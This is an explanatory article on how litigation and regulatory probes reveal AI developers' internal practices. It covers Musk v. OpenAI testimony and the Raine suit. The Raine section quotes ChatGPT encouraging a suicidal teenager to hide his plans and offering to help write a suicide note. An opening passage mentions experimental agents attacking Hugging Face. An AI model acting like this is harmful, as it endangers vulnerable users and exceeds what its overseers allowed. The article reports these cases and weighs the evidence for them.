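# What lawsuits and regulatory probes have revealed about AI developers' internal practices

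## How a developer's private records become public

The companies that train frontier AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, choose most of what outsiders learn about their work. They publish safety policies and test results but keep their chat messages, test logs and board papers private. However, a court can order a developer to hand records to its opponent in a lawsuit, and a regulator can demand them before any lawsuit exists. In the United States, a company founder, injured users, bereaved families, copyright owners, business rivals, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general have all used these powers against AI developers. The powers matter especially for models that a developer runs only inside the company. Concern about such models grew after July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,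 and California sued OpenAI over the attack.

Many of the records that a developer hands over in a lawsuit or investigation stay with the opposing lawyers or the agency. Court and agency procedures largely determine which ones become public.

### The message in a private lawsuit

Suppose an engineer at a developer writes to a colleague on the company's chat system, "No time for the drug-dosage test, we ship Thursday." The test would have checked whether a new chatbot recommends dangerous doses of medicine, and the developer promised in its published safety policy to run it before every release. Months later, a user takes too much of a drug on the chatbot's advice and ends up in the hospital, unaware that the message exists.

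The user, now the plaintiff, opens a lawsuit by filing a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, this document describes the plaintiff's injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for a remedy, such as money. It need not contain proof. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a factual claim must either have evidence behind it or, if the plaintiff labels it accordingly, be likely to gain evidence after further investigation. The usual label is "on information and belief", which Nolo's legal dictionary entry *Information and Belief* says often means that the person lacks personal knowledge but believes the information to be correct. In one case before the Delaware Superior Court, 43 of the complaint's 144 paragraphs relied on the phrase. The plaintiff in the dosage case has a chat transcript and the published policy,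 and can only infer that somebody skipped the test. Anyone may read the complaint through PACER, the federal courts' online records service, so the public first reads about the skipped test as a guess by someone who has not seen the message.

The developer generally has 21 days to answer. It can instead file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at once. The U.S. Courts guide for journalists lists the usual arguments: the court has no authority over the case, the plaintiff delivered the papers improperly, the law recognizes no such claim, or the plaintiff has no real connection to the harm. None of these depends on whether anyone skipped a test. A denial lets the case continue but is not evidence of what is in the company's chat archive. If the judge grants the motion, the message may stay in that archive permanently.

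In discovery, the next stage, each side can compel the other to produce documents, answer written questions and give sworn testimony. Rule 26, as printed in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, requires both sides to identify early on the documents they may use to support their own case. The engineer's message hurts the developer, so the developer need not volunteer it. The plaintiff has to ask, perhaps for all communications about safety tests that staff skipped before the launch. The developer must then produce what is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, except for privileged material, chiefly communications with lawyers. This duty can cover even documents that a jury would not be allowed to see.

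The plaintiff's lawyers now have the message, but it is still not public. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Filing of Discovery Documents* explains that the parties must keep discovery requests, responses and depositions out of the court's file until they use them in the case or the court orders otherwise. A protective order may also forbid the lawyers to share the material. An outsider has little legal basis for demanding it. In the Seventh Circuit's *Diane Bond v. Edwin Utreras* (2009), a journalist sought records of complaints against police officers that a city had produced in discovery but nobody had filed. Prison Legal News' *Non-Parties Can’t Get Discovery that was Never Filed with Court* reports that the appeals court rejected the request because neither the federal rules nor the First Amendment gave outsiders a right to such material. Disputes over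 discovery do appear in the public file. If the developer resists the request and the plaintiff asks the judge to intervene, a reader of the file can learn that the plaintiff wants the test records, though not what they contain.

The plaintiff's lawyer can then question the engineer in a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before trial and outside the courtroom. Lawyers for both sides may ask questions, and a court reporter produces a word-for-word transcript. The engineer might confirm the message, or might change its meaning by explaining that another team ran the test on Wednesday night. Journalists have no right to attend, and U.S. Courts notes that deposition records often stay with the lawyers.

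The message usually becomes public only when one side submits it to the court as an exhibit, which can happen well before trial. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no factual dispute requires one, and may attach documents and deposition transcripts to its brief. The public can read them unless a judge seals the filing, but may see only excerpts. The Tennessee court, for instance, accepts only those that bear directly on the matter at hand, so the engineer's one line might appear without the forty messages around it.

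At trial the judge decides which exhibits the jury may see. Courts are wary of hearsay, meaning a statement from outside the courtroom that one side offers as proof of what it asserts. The engineer's message fits that description, but under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*, an employee's statement about a matter within the job does not count as hearsay when an opponent offers it against the employer. The developer could not use this rule to show the jury a second engineer's message calling the company's testing superb, and would need another rule or a live witness. Damaging messages are therefore easier to get into a trial record than reassuring ones, which is a reason for caution when such a record makes a company look uniformly bad.

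The trial takes place in open court, and some courts post the exhibits online when a case draws wide interest. Exhibits that the judge excludes do not enter the case file, as the Digital Media Law Project notes. At the end of the trial, the jury finds for the plaintiff if a "preponderance of the evidence" supports the claims, meaning they are more likely true than not.

According to U.S. Courts, the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial, by a judge's order or a settlement, and the settlement terms and discovery records may both stay confidential. If the developer settles with the user a week after the engineer's deposition, a few lawyers may be the only people outside the company who ever read the message.

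### The message in an agency probe

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer-protection and competition law, can investigate a company without waiting for a user to be injured and before accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Its main tool in consumer matters is the civil investigative demand (CID). In a memo on its powers, the FTC (2025) explains that a CID can require documents and oral testimony, like a subpoena, as well as written answers to questions. For example, the agency could ask a developer to list every safety test it skipped before a launch and to name who decided. State attorneys general issue investigative subpoenas, which work in a similar way.

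The public generally does not see the demand when it is sent. The FTC ordinarily keeps even the existence of an investigation confidential, though it may confirm one that the company has already disclosed in a press release or a public filing.

The developer's lawyers then negotiate with the agency's staff over which records to hand over, from which years and by what date. If the talks fail, the developer can petition the FTC's commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it loses and still refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and defying the court's order brings penalties for contempt. Such a dispute can make a confidential probe public. *The Federal Trade Commission’s Enforcement Authority and Consumer Protection Priorities* (Cole, Kraver and Nash, 2025) includes an order in which the FTC refused such a petition, and the order's title names the company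 under investigation. A developer that wants to keep a probe private therefore has a reason to cooperate.

Once the developer hands over its records, the agency's staff have the engineer's message. Federal law sets conditions for keeping it confidential. The FTC may share it with other enforcement agencies, but the public still cannot see it at this step.

The next step depends on the staff's assessment of the records. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can sue in federal court or bring a case before an administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence within the agency and makes findings of fact. The agency's complaint is public and may quote the message. Although it is still an accusation, it tends to deserve more weight than the injured user's complaint because the agency has already seen the company's files.

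The developer may prefer to settle. In the FTC's own process, it can sign a consent agreement "without admitting liability", and the agency then usually publishes the proposed order for thirty days of public comment. The public can read the charges and the company's promises about its future conduct, but the charges remain untested.

The probe may also end without further action. JD Supra's *The Art of Responding to an FTC CID*, written from the defense side, describes this as one outcome a good lawyer may obtain. The message then stays in a government file, and outsiders cannot tell whether the staff found nothing wrong, found something they could not prove, or moved on to other priorities.

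Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even when it isn't investigating a particular violation. It may publish parts of what it learns, so the skipped test might become public years later in one line of an industry report.

### Grades of evidence

The public can learn that the developer skipped the dosage test through any of these routes, but the support for that fact varies widely. The table is ordered roughly from the weakest support to the strongest.

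| Grade | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation "on information and belief" | "On information and belief, the company never tested the chatbot's advice on doses." | Whether any record supports it |
| The company's own published document, quoted in a complaint | "We test dosage advice before every release," from the safety policy | Whether staff kept the promise |
| Internal document | "No time for the drug-dosage test, we ship Thursday." | Whether the writer was right, and what happened afterward |
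| Sworn testimony under cross-examination | The engineer testifies that nobody ran the test, and holds to that when the developer's lawyer presses. | What the witness did not see or misremembers |
| Admission to a regulator | The company writes, in answer to a CID, that it did not run the test. | Anything that the agency did not ask |
| Finding by a judge or jury | After a trial, the judge finds that the company skipped the test. | Whether the finding survives an appeal |

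The order is not strict. A published policy is excellent evidence of what a company promised but poor evidence of what it did. Internal messages are useful because their writers probably did not expect outsiders to read them, but people at work exaggerate, joke and get things wrong. Courts find such errors mainly through cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyer questions a witness. The official notes to the federal hearsay rules, published by GovInfo, call it a "vital feature" of the Anglo-American system and add that a witness may find it harder to lie in front of the person the lie would hurt. A few lines that one side picks from a deposition transcript deserve less trust than testimony that a jury heard in full.

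A claim's grade does not rise when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, because the judge has not found that the allegations are true. A settlement does not raise it either, because a company that settles has admitted nothing unless it says so.

Even a verdict may not settle the truth about a revealed practice, because a jury answers only the questions the judge puts to it. According to U.S. Courts, these are generally whether the defendant is responsible for harming the plaintiff and, if so, how much it must pay. Jurors in the dosage case could believe every word of the message and still side with the developer because the user would have taken the pills anyway. The developer could also win because the user sued too late, a defense that the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Civil Actions* gives as an example, and the jury might then never consider the test. A win for the plaintiff can be just as ambiguous,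 since the jurors may have found the chatbot's warnings inadequate without ever agreeing about the test. The exhibits and testimony are therefore often a better guide to how the company works than the verdict is.

### Internal use

The dosage case concerns a product that the public could use. *Internal use* means running a model inside the company that built it, for research, testing, coding or other work, whether or not the company ever releases it. Researchers more often write of "internal deployment", which is slightly narrower. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and distinguishes it from development, in which a tool exists but does not yet do operational work. The wider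 term includes testing, since an agent under test can also do damage. It also avoids the need to decide when deployment begins, which is hard in practice. Kwon and Casper observe that a model may pass from experiment to everyday reliance with no single moment that counts as deployment.

If the skipped test had instead concerned an agent that writes the company's own code and that no customer uses, the engineer could have sent the same message, but no user would have gone to the hospital. There would probably be no plaintiff, no complaint and no discovery. A complaint would also have little evidence to start from. A released product produces user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, regardless of what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces none of these signals. Many records may well exist, but outsiders do not know to ask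 for them.

A lawsuit about something else could still uncover the message, but only if it bears on a claim or defense in that suit. Regulators have a related difficulty. A proposed federal law would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem: officials cannot request materials from a company if they do not know the law covers it. The FTC can more easily decide which companies to question because it already knows who the large developers are, but its staff would still have to guess which internal systems to ask about.

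A request for records is harder to write when it concerns an internal model. A released model comes in dated versions, so a lawyer can ask for the tests of a particular version. Staff may retrain an internal model repeatedly, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants, with no release to mark the changes. Such a model may also run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than anything on sale, including the ability to change code or launch training runs. The hardest records to obtain can therefore concern some of the riskiest uses.

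State law has begun to require some disclosure, mostly to officials. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of "catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage. According to a legislative bill analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Kwon and Casper add that officials receive no underlying test data and cannot independently check what a company tells them. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects certain employees who raise concerns. An engineer's message about a skipped internal test is thus more likely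 to come out after an accident, or because a colleague reports it, than through a quarterly summary.

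## Musk v. OpenAI: what discovery and a public trial showed

In spring 2026, a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard former directors and senior staff of OpenAI testify about how its leaders ran the company. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival developer, had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning the charitable purpose of his donations. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so OpenAI won without a ruling on whether his accusations were true. The case still made public internal messages and sworn testimony, including some about how OpenAI reviewed new models and what its chief executive told the board.

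### How a dispute about donations reached safety records

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Musk gave it $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. In *Musk v. Altman*, he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, a major investor.

Musk's main claim was breach of a charitable trust. Such a trust can arise when a donor gives money for a particular charitable purpose, and whoever holds the money must use it for that purpose. According to a January 2026 ruling quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, Musk claimed to have made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. He also claimed that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked for tens of billions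 of dollars for OpenAI's charitable arm, the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 conversion to a for-profit structure, and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported. They also called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor.

Safety entered the case through the charity's purpose, as neither of Musk's two terms mentions it. In closing arguments, Musk's side said that OpenAI's founding charter required it to prioritize AI safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. On that view, a chief executive who skipped a safety review was neglecting the purpose for which the nonprofit held its money.

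The board's knowledge also mattered, because a nonprofit has no owners to protect their investment, so its directors have to check that the staff pursue the mission. They can do so only if the chief executive tells them what the company is doing. Records about safety reviews, and about the directors' brief removal of Altman in November 2023, were therefore relevant to the claim and open to discovery.

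Musk's lawyers could also demand records from people who had left the company. A catalogue of trial exhibits on Hugging Face lists a Slack message that board member Helen Toner sent to staff three days after the firing, announcing Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. The document's label suggests that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who has since left OpenAI, handed it over in response to a subpoena from Musk.

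Discovery exposed Musk's correspondence as well. One defense exhibit contains private messages from December 2024 in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which also develops AI, told Musk that Meta had written to California's attorney general in support of the lawsuit.

The two sides argued for months before trial over how much of this material the jury would see. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* records briefs from February 2026 about whether jurors should hear about AI safety, the Altman firing and the approvals that state attorneys general had given OpenAI. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted at least part of Musk's request to exclude the attorneys general's decisions (*Motions in Limine and Daubert Motion*, 2026). The same order dealt with requests to seal documents, so the public record is incomplete even though the trial was public.

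### From 26 claims to one question

Musk sued in August 2024 and expanded the case that November. *First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) listed 26 claims over 107 pages, including racketeering, self-dealing and breach of fiduciary duty. Musk's co-plaintiffs were Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, and xAI. The complaint was "verified", meaning a plaintiff swore to its contents. This gives it somewhat more weight than an ordinary complaint, but only on matters that the plaintiff knew first-hand. OpenAI answered in April 2025 and filed counterclaims against Musk.

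In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the charitable-trust claim, though she said the evidence for it was unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped the fraud claims shortly before trial, and the jury heard only two of the original 26 claims: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury would also consider Microsoft's part in the alleged breach. If Musk won, the judge would decide on remedies in a second stage.

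The trial began in late April. Musk testified for three days that week, and Altman took the stand on May 12. The court streamed live audio on YouTube from May 4, as announced in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial*. Listeners could hear the full testimony of most of the former OpenAI staff, but not Musk's first days on the stand.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The deadline differed by claim, and OpenAI had argued that any harm occurred before August 5, 2021, for the first count, August 5, 2022, for the second and November 14, 2021, for the third, according to The American Bazaar. The first two dates are three and two years before Musk filed the suit. The third, apparently for the claim against Microsoft, is three years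 before the amended complaint.

These dates limit what anyone can infer from the verdict. Most of the safety evidence concerned later events, such as the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and the firing of Altman, both in November 2023. Jurors could have concluded that Musk should have sued sooner whether or not they believed that evidence.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide the questions of Microsoft's role or OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands", the rule that a plaintiff who behaved wrongly in the same matter may forfeit some remedies. OpenAI had based that defense on Musk's efforts to hire its staff for a rival business.

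The jury was also only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. Her statement concerns only the deadline. On the grades of evidence described earlier, the court's finding is the strongest item in the case, but it does not address how OpenAI handled safety.

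Musk called the outcome a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested the appeal would be difficult because the deadline was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. The jury's verdict was advisory, which complicates the appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the appeal would depend on the judge's own decision.

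Musk's team was still preparing the appeal in late May, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. No ruling on it appears to have followed by early December. In July, Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft from his original case. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted the claims' prospects because the judge had been skeptical of them. New discovery on those claims would probably concern the companies' partnership more than safety testing.

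### What the board was told

OpenAI's directors fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and reinstated him within days. At trial, Musk's lawyers used the episode to argue that the nonprofit's board could not control the company. Most of their evidence concerned Altman's honesty.

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in 2018, voted to fire Altman and resigned after his return. Jurors watched parts of her video deposition, in which she said the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described a "toxic culture" in which others copied the dishonesty, and growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit business.

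McCauley sat in the meetings, and her sworn testimony is good evidence that directors distrusted Altman. It is weaker evidence that any particular statement of his was false, because much of it is general. She also had a reason to defend her own vote, and the jury saw only segments of her deposition.

Toner, who had voted with McCauley, also testified. Musk's lawyers cited testimony from her, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, when they attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Toner's Slack message helps date the events of that weekend but is little evidence of whether Altman had misled the board beforehand.

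Sutskever made the most direct written accusation in the fall of 2023, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. The first page of a document he prepared for the independent directors accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In a deposition, Sutskever said that either the director Adam D'Angelo or all three independent directors had asked for supporting screenshots, but he no longer remembered which. At trial he said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing.

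Sutskever wrote the document before there was a lawsuit, which is an advantage over most trial evidence. But he wrote it to persuade directors who were considering whether to act against Altman, so it is more like a prosecutor's brief than a casual message between colleagues. Most of the screenshots came from Murati.

Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Sutskever relied on her screenshots, so an error by Murati could have entered both accounts. But her testimony is stronger than a director's impression because she worked directly under Altman and could describe her own dealings with him.

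A text exchange between Murati and Altman drew far more public attention. During the crisis over his firing, Altman asked whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange inspired many memes, according to Fortune (2026). The messages are authentic and vivid, but they describe how the crisis was going and don't show whether Altman had lied.

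Altman denied the accusation under oath, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyers also questioned him about OpenAI's dealings with companies he had a stake in, including the payments firm Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board he had chaired until recently. Such stakes give directors a reason to want full information from a chief executive, though a stake alone does not show that a deal was bad for OpenAI.

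Altman's denial was made under oath, as were the statements against him, and he had more to lose than any other witness. His critics had their own interests, since three of them had voted to remove him. But several people who had worked closely with Altman in different positions described a similar problem. Their testimony supports a fairly confident conclusion that the board did not trust its main source of information in 2023. It does not establish how often Altman misled the directors, or whether he did so on purpose.

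### Safety reviews before release

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, separate from OpenAI's board of directors. It was meant to review new models for serious risks before either company released them. In principle, it gave people concerned with safety a chance to stop or delay a launch.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. OpenAI's lawyers had the opportunity to challenge her account. The procedural failure she described is serious because a review after launch cannot prevent harm from the launch, but it does not show that the model hurt anyone. Because Microsoft carried out the deployment, the episode is better evidence of whether OpenAI could hold a powerful partner to an agreed procedure than of how OpenAI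 made its own release decisions.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo asked David Schizer about this. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

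Molo had asked Schizer to assume that the facts were true, so Schizer's answer does not confirm that the events happened. To establish that, a court needs a record of the release decision or a witness who took part in it. Schizer did offer a standard for judging the conduct. In his view, if a chief executive misleads a safety-focused nonprofit about a review, the directors have a problem whatever the model does afterward. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far.

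Campbell also testified about the staff who did safety work. Her AGI Readiness Team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. A separate Superalignment Team worked on keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. Late in 2024, Campbell learned that OpenAI would dissolve her team. The company also disbanded the Superalignment Team. It offered members the chance to find other jobs inside OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that suited her and left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfill its mission without such safety work, The Mendocino Voice reported.

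Campbell also said that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there, and she worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She was well placed to report the fact that the teams closed, but her view of the effect is an informed opinion, and a company can move safety work to other groups without abandoning it.

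OpenAI's lawyers argued in cross-examination that developing AI takes enormous computing power, which the company got through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed that computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." She also told the court that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This concession deserves some weight because she was Musk's witness and was criticizing her former employer. However, it only compares the two companies and does not rebut her account of what happened in India.

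Lawyers for injured users have since quoted some of this evidence in complaints against OpenAI, but quoting it does not make it any stronger.

### Control of the nonprofit

OpenAI's broader defense was that the nonprofit had become much richer. Its lawyer Randall Jackson said the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit company was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked Schizer whether there was any part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if the board had done its duty. He had criticized Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and a restructuring of its stake in 2025, saying that in both deals the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. This opinion, too, depended partly on facts that Musk's lawyers had yet to prove, and Jackson objected that Schizer could not value OpenAI's intellectual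 property.

Molo returned to the point in his closing argument. He said the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, remained nominally in charge, but its leaders had hired employees only a month before the trial and its main work had become grant-making. A lawyer's closing argument is not evidence. But if his description is accurate, the $200 billion does not settle whether the foundation can oversee the company in practice, because a foundation with few staff of its own has to rely heavily on the company for information about safety.

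### Musk's own conduct

OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that Musk had wanted the power he now accused Altman of abusing. In 2017 the founders considered a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority interest. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he would have appointed four members of a 12-member board, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have appointed one each. Musk told jurors that new investment would have quickly reduced his majority.

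Altman testified that Musk had also proposed a merger with his car company, Tesla, and had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. He said the founders objected because they felt that no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman's account of these private conversations is self-interested. The evidence for the 2017 plan is stronger because Musk himself discussed it on the stand and disputed only how long his majority would last.

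Musk presented himself as a defender of safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt spent hours challenging that picture and implied that Musk worried more whenever someone else was in charge. Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI employee, testified about a 2018 outburst by Musk over safety. The incident is relevant to Musk's attitude at the time but is too old to reveal much about either company's current practice.

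*Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Musk also failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial and made several concessions in cross-examination, including one about xAI's use of OpenAI's models. Statements that hurt the speaker's own side tend to be more reliable than accusations against an opponent, and few outsiders could otherwise have learned about that use from the head of xAI.

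None of this rebuts the testimony about OpenAI. A plaintiff who wanted control of a company may still be right that its leaders misled the board. Musk's conduct might have mattered legally through the unclean-hands defense, but the jury never considered that defense because its verdict rested on timing.

### The judge's limit on extinction testimony

Musk's lawyers wanted to explain why safety mattered so much to the charity. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that one of them, Molo, told Judge Gonzalez Rogers, "We all could die because of AI." She replied that it was ironic for Musk to be building a company in the same field despite such risks, and said she suspected that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands. She then barred testimony on the subject, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

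The ruling follows from the claims, because whether AI could destroy humanity would not help a jury decide what Musk's donations were for or whether he had sued in time. Such testimony might also have frightened jurors into favoring one side. Safety was still a major theme of the trial, but mostly as a matter of promises and honesty. Jurors could hear that a model had not gone through its review, but they did not have to decide whether its capabilities were dangerous or whether the review would have found anything.

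### What the trial revealed about internal use

The reported evidence on safety mostly concerned public releases. The Deployment Safety Board reviewed models before deployment, Microsoft's early launch in India gave outside users access to a model, and GPT-4 Turbo was a commercial product. Musk's claims gave the lawyers little reason to ask which unreleased models OpenAI's staff were running, what permissions those models had, or who monitored them.

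The testimony about the board has some indirect relevance to the oversight of internal models. If the chief executive does not tell directors about a new product, they can read about it in the news or try it, but for a model that only employees use, they depend almost entirely on what staff choose to report. Directors who could not trust Altman's account of the company would therefore have been less able to oversee internal models than public ones. This is an inference from how the company worked in 2023, and OpenAI has since changed its board and corporate structure.

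The closing of the Superalignment Team is similarly relevant because keeping AI under human control matters inside a company as much as outside it. But Campbell's testimony does not establish which internal safeguards disappeared with the team, or whether other staff took over its work. Musk's admission about xAI is more directly relevant because it concerns how a developer used AI models in its own work. However, those models belonged to a competitor, so the admission does not show how a company uses its own unreleased systems.

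## Injury and wrongful-death suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He came to confide in it about wanting to die, and took his own life on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August, and dozens of other users and families have since brought similar suits. None of these cases appears to have reached a jury by early December 2026. The Raines lacked the kind of testimony Musk's lawyers obtained, so they built their account of OpenAI's internal decisions mainly from news reports and OpenAI's own published documents.

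The strongest evidence in the case is Adam's chat history. In exchanges quoted in the Raines' amended complaint, ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his plans from his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. The transcripts are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of why OpenAI built it that way. On that question, the Raines allege that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and twice loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm.

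### One week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google was due to present its new Gemini model. In their original suit, the Raines alleged that Altman had moved the launch forward to compete with Google, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. In their amended complaint of October 22, 2025, they allege that OpenAI met the new date by compressing "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week" and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time.

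The Raines allege their own experiences from personal knowledge and everything else, including this, on information and belief. They also sued up to ten unnamed employees who allegedly took part in decisions to bypass safety testing, and said they would add the names once they learned them. They had probably not seen the records of the launch decision, since those would likely show who made it.

Most of the quotations behind the claim come from one Washington Post article, published in July 2024 and reprinted in the Sun Journal. The reporters spoke to three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They also interviewed an anonymous representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests new models for catastrophic risks.

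| Words in the Raines' complaint | First source | What the complaint changes or leaves out | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe" | One of the Post's three anonymous sources | The Raines call the speaker an OpenAI employee; the Post says only that the person was familiar with the matter | Anonymous statement to the press |
| Testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it" | The preparedness team's representative, in the Post | The representative also said that one week was enough to complete the tests | Anonymous statement on the company's behalf |
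| Employees were "dismayed" about the "vaunted new preparedness protocol" | The Post's reporters, in their own words | The same sentence says that the employees expected the model to pass | Journalists' summary |
| "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | Jan Leike, co-leader of the Superalignment Team, on X after resigning | The remark is about the company in general | Public statement by a named insider |
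| "rushed and not very solid" safety work | William Saunders, a former research engineer, in a podcast interview | Saunders resigned in February 2024, before the launch | Public statement by a named insider |

None of these people was under oath, and none of the quotations comes from an internal document. OpenAI's lawyers also cannot cross-examine unnamed newspaper sources. Anonymous statements still have some value, because the reporters presumably knew who was speaking and people who fear retaliation may have true information.

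According to the Post, OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before testing of the model had begun. That suggests managers treated the date as fixed, but it does not show that they would have released a model that failed its tests. The preparedness representative told the Post that company leaders, including Murati, had agreed in April on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team also did practice runs in the weeks before the launch and scheduled human evaluators in several cities.

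The Post reported that testers compressed the evaluations into a week despite complaints from employees. The Raines also claim that OpenAI had planned months of evaluations and that Altman had rejected a request for more time, neither of which the article reported. They attribute the first claim to unspecified "reports" and give no source for the second.

They also write that the launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers, beginning with Sutskever, who resigned the next day. But the Post noted that Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's reinstatement in November 2023, so the timing of the announcement is weak evidence of his reasons.

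OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a longer period of testing than a single week. It says that more than 100 outside testers took part in "red teaming", deliberately trying to make successive versions of the model misbehave, from early March to late June 2024. Some of this testing took place after the public launch, however, and the early testers worked with unfinished versions.

The bigger difficulty for the Raines is that the preparedness team's hurried tests were meant to find catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI defined these as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. A chatbot's conversations with one suicidal teenager fall outside that definition. Even complete records of the week might therefore contain nothing about how OpenAI tested conversations like Adam's, though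 they could support a broader argument that the company put launch dates ahead of safety.

OpenAI probably ran its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o in about a week, since both its critics and its own representative say so. Whether a week was too short is still disputed. The claim that Altman overruled his safety staff is still only an allegation.

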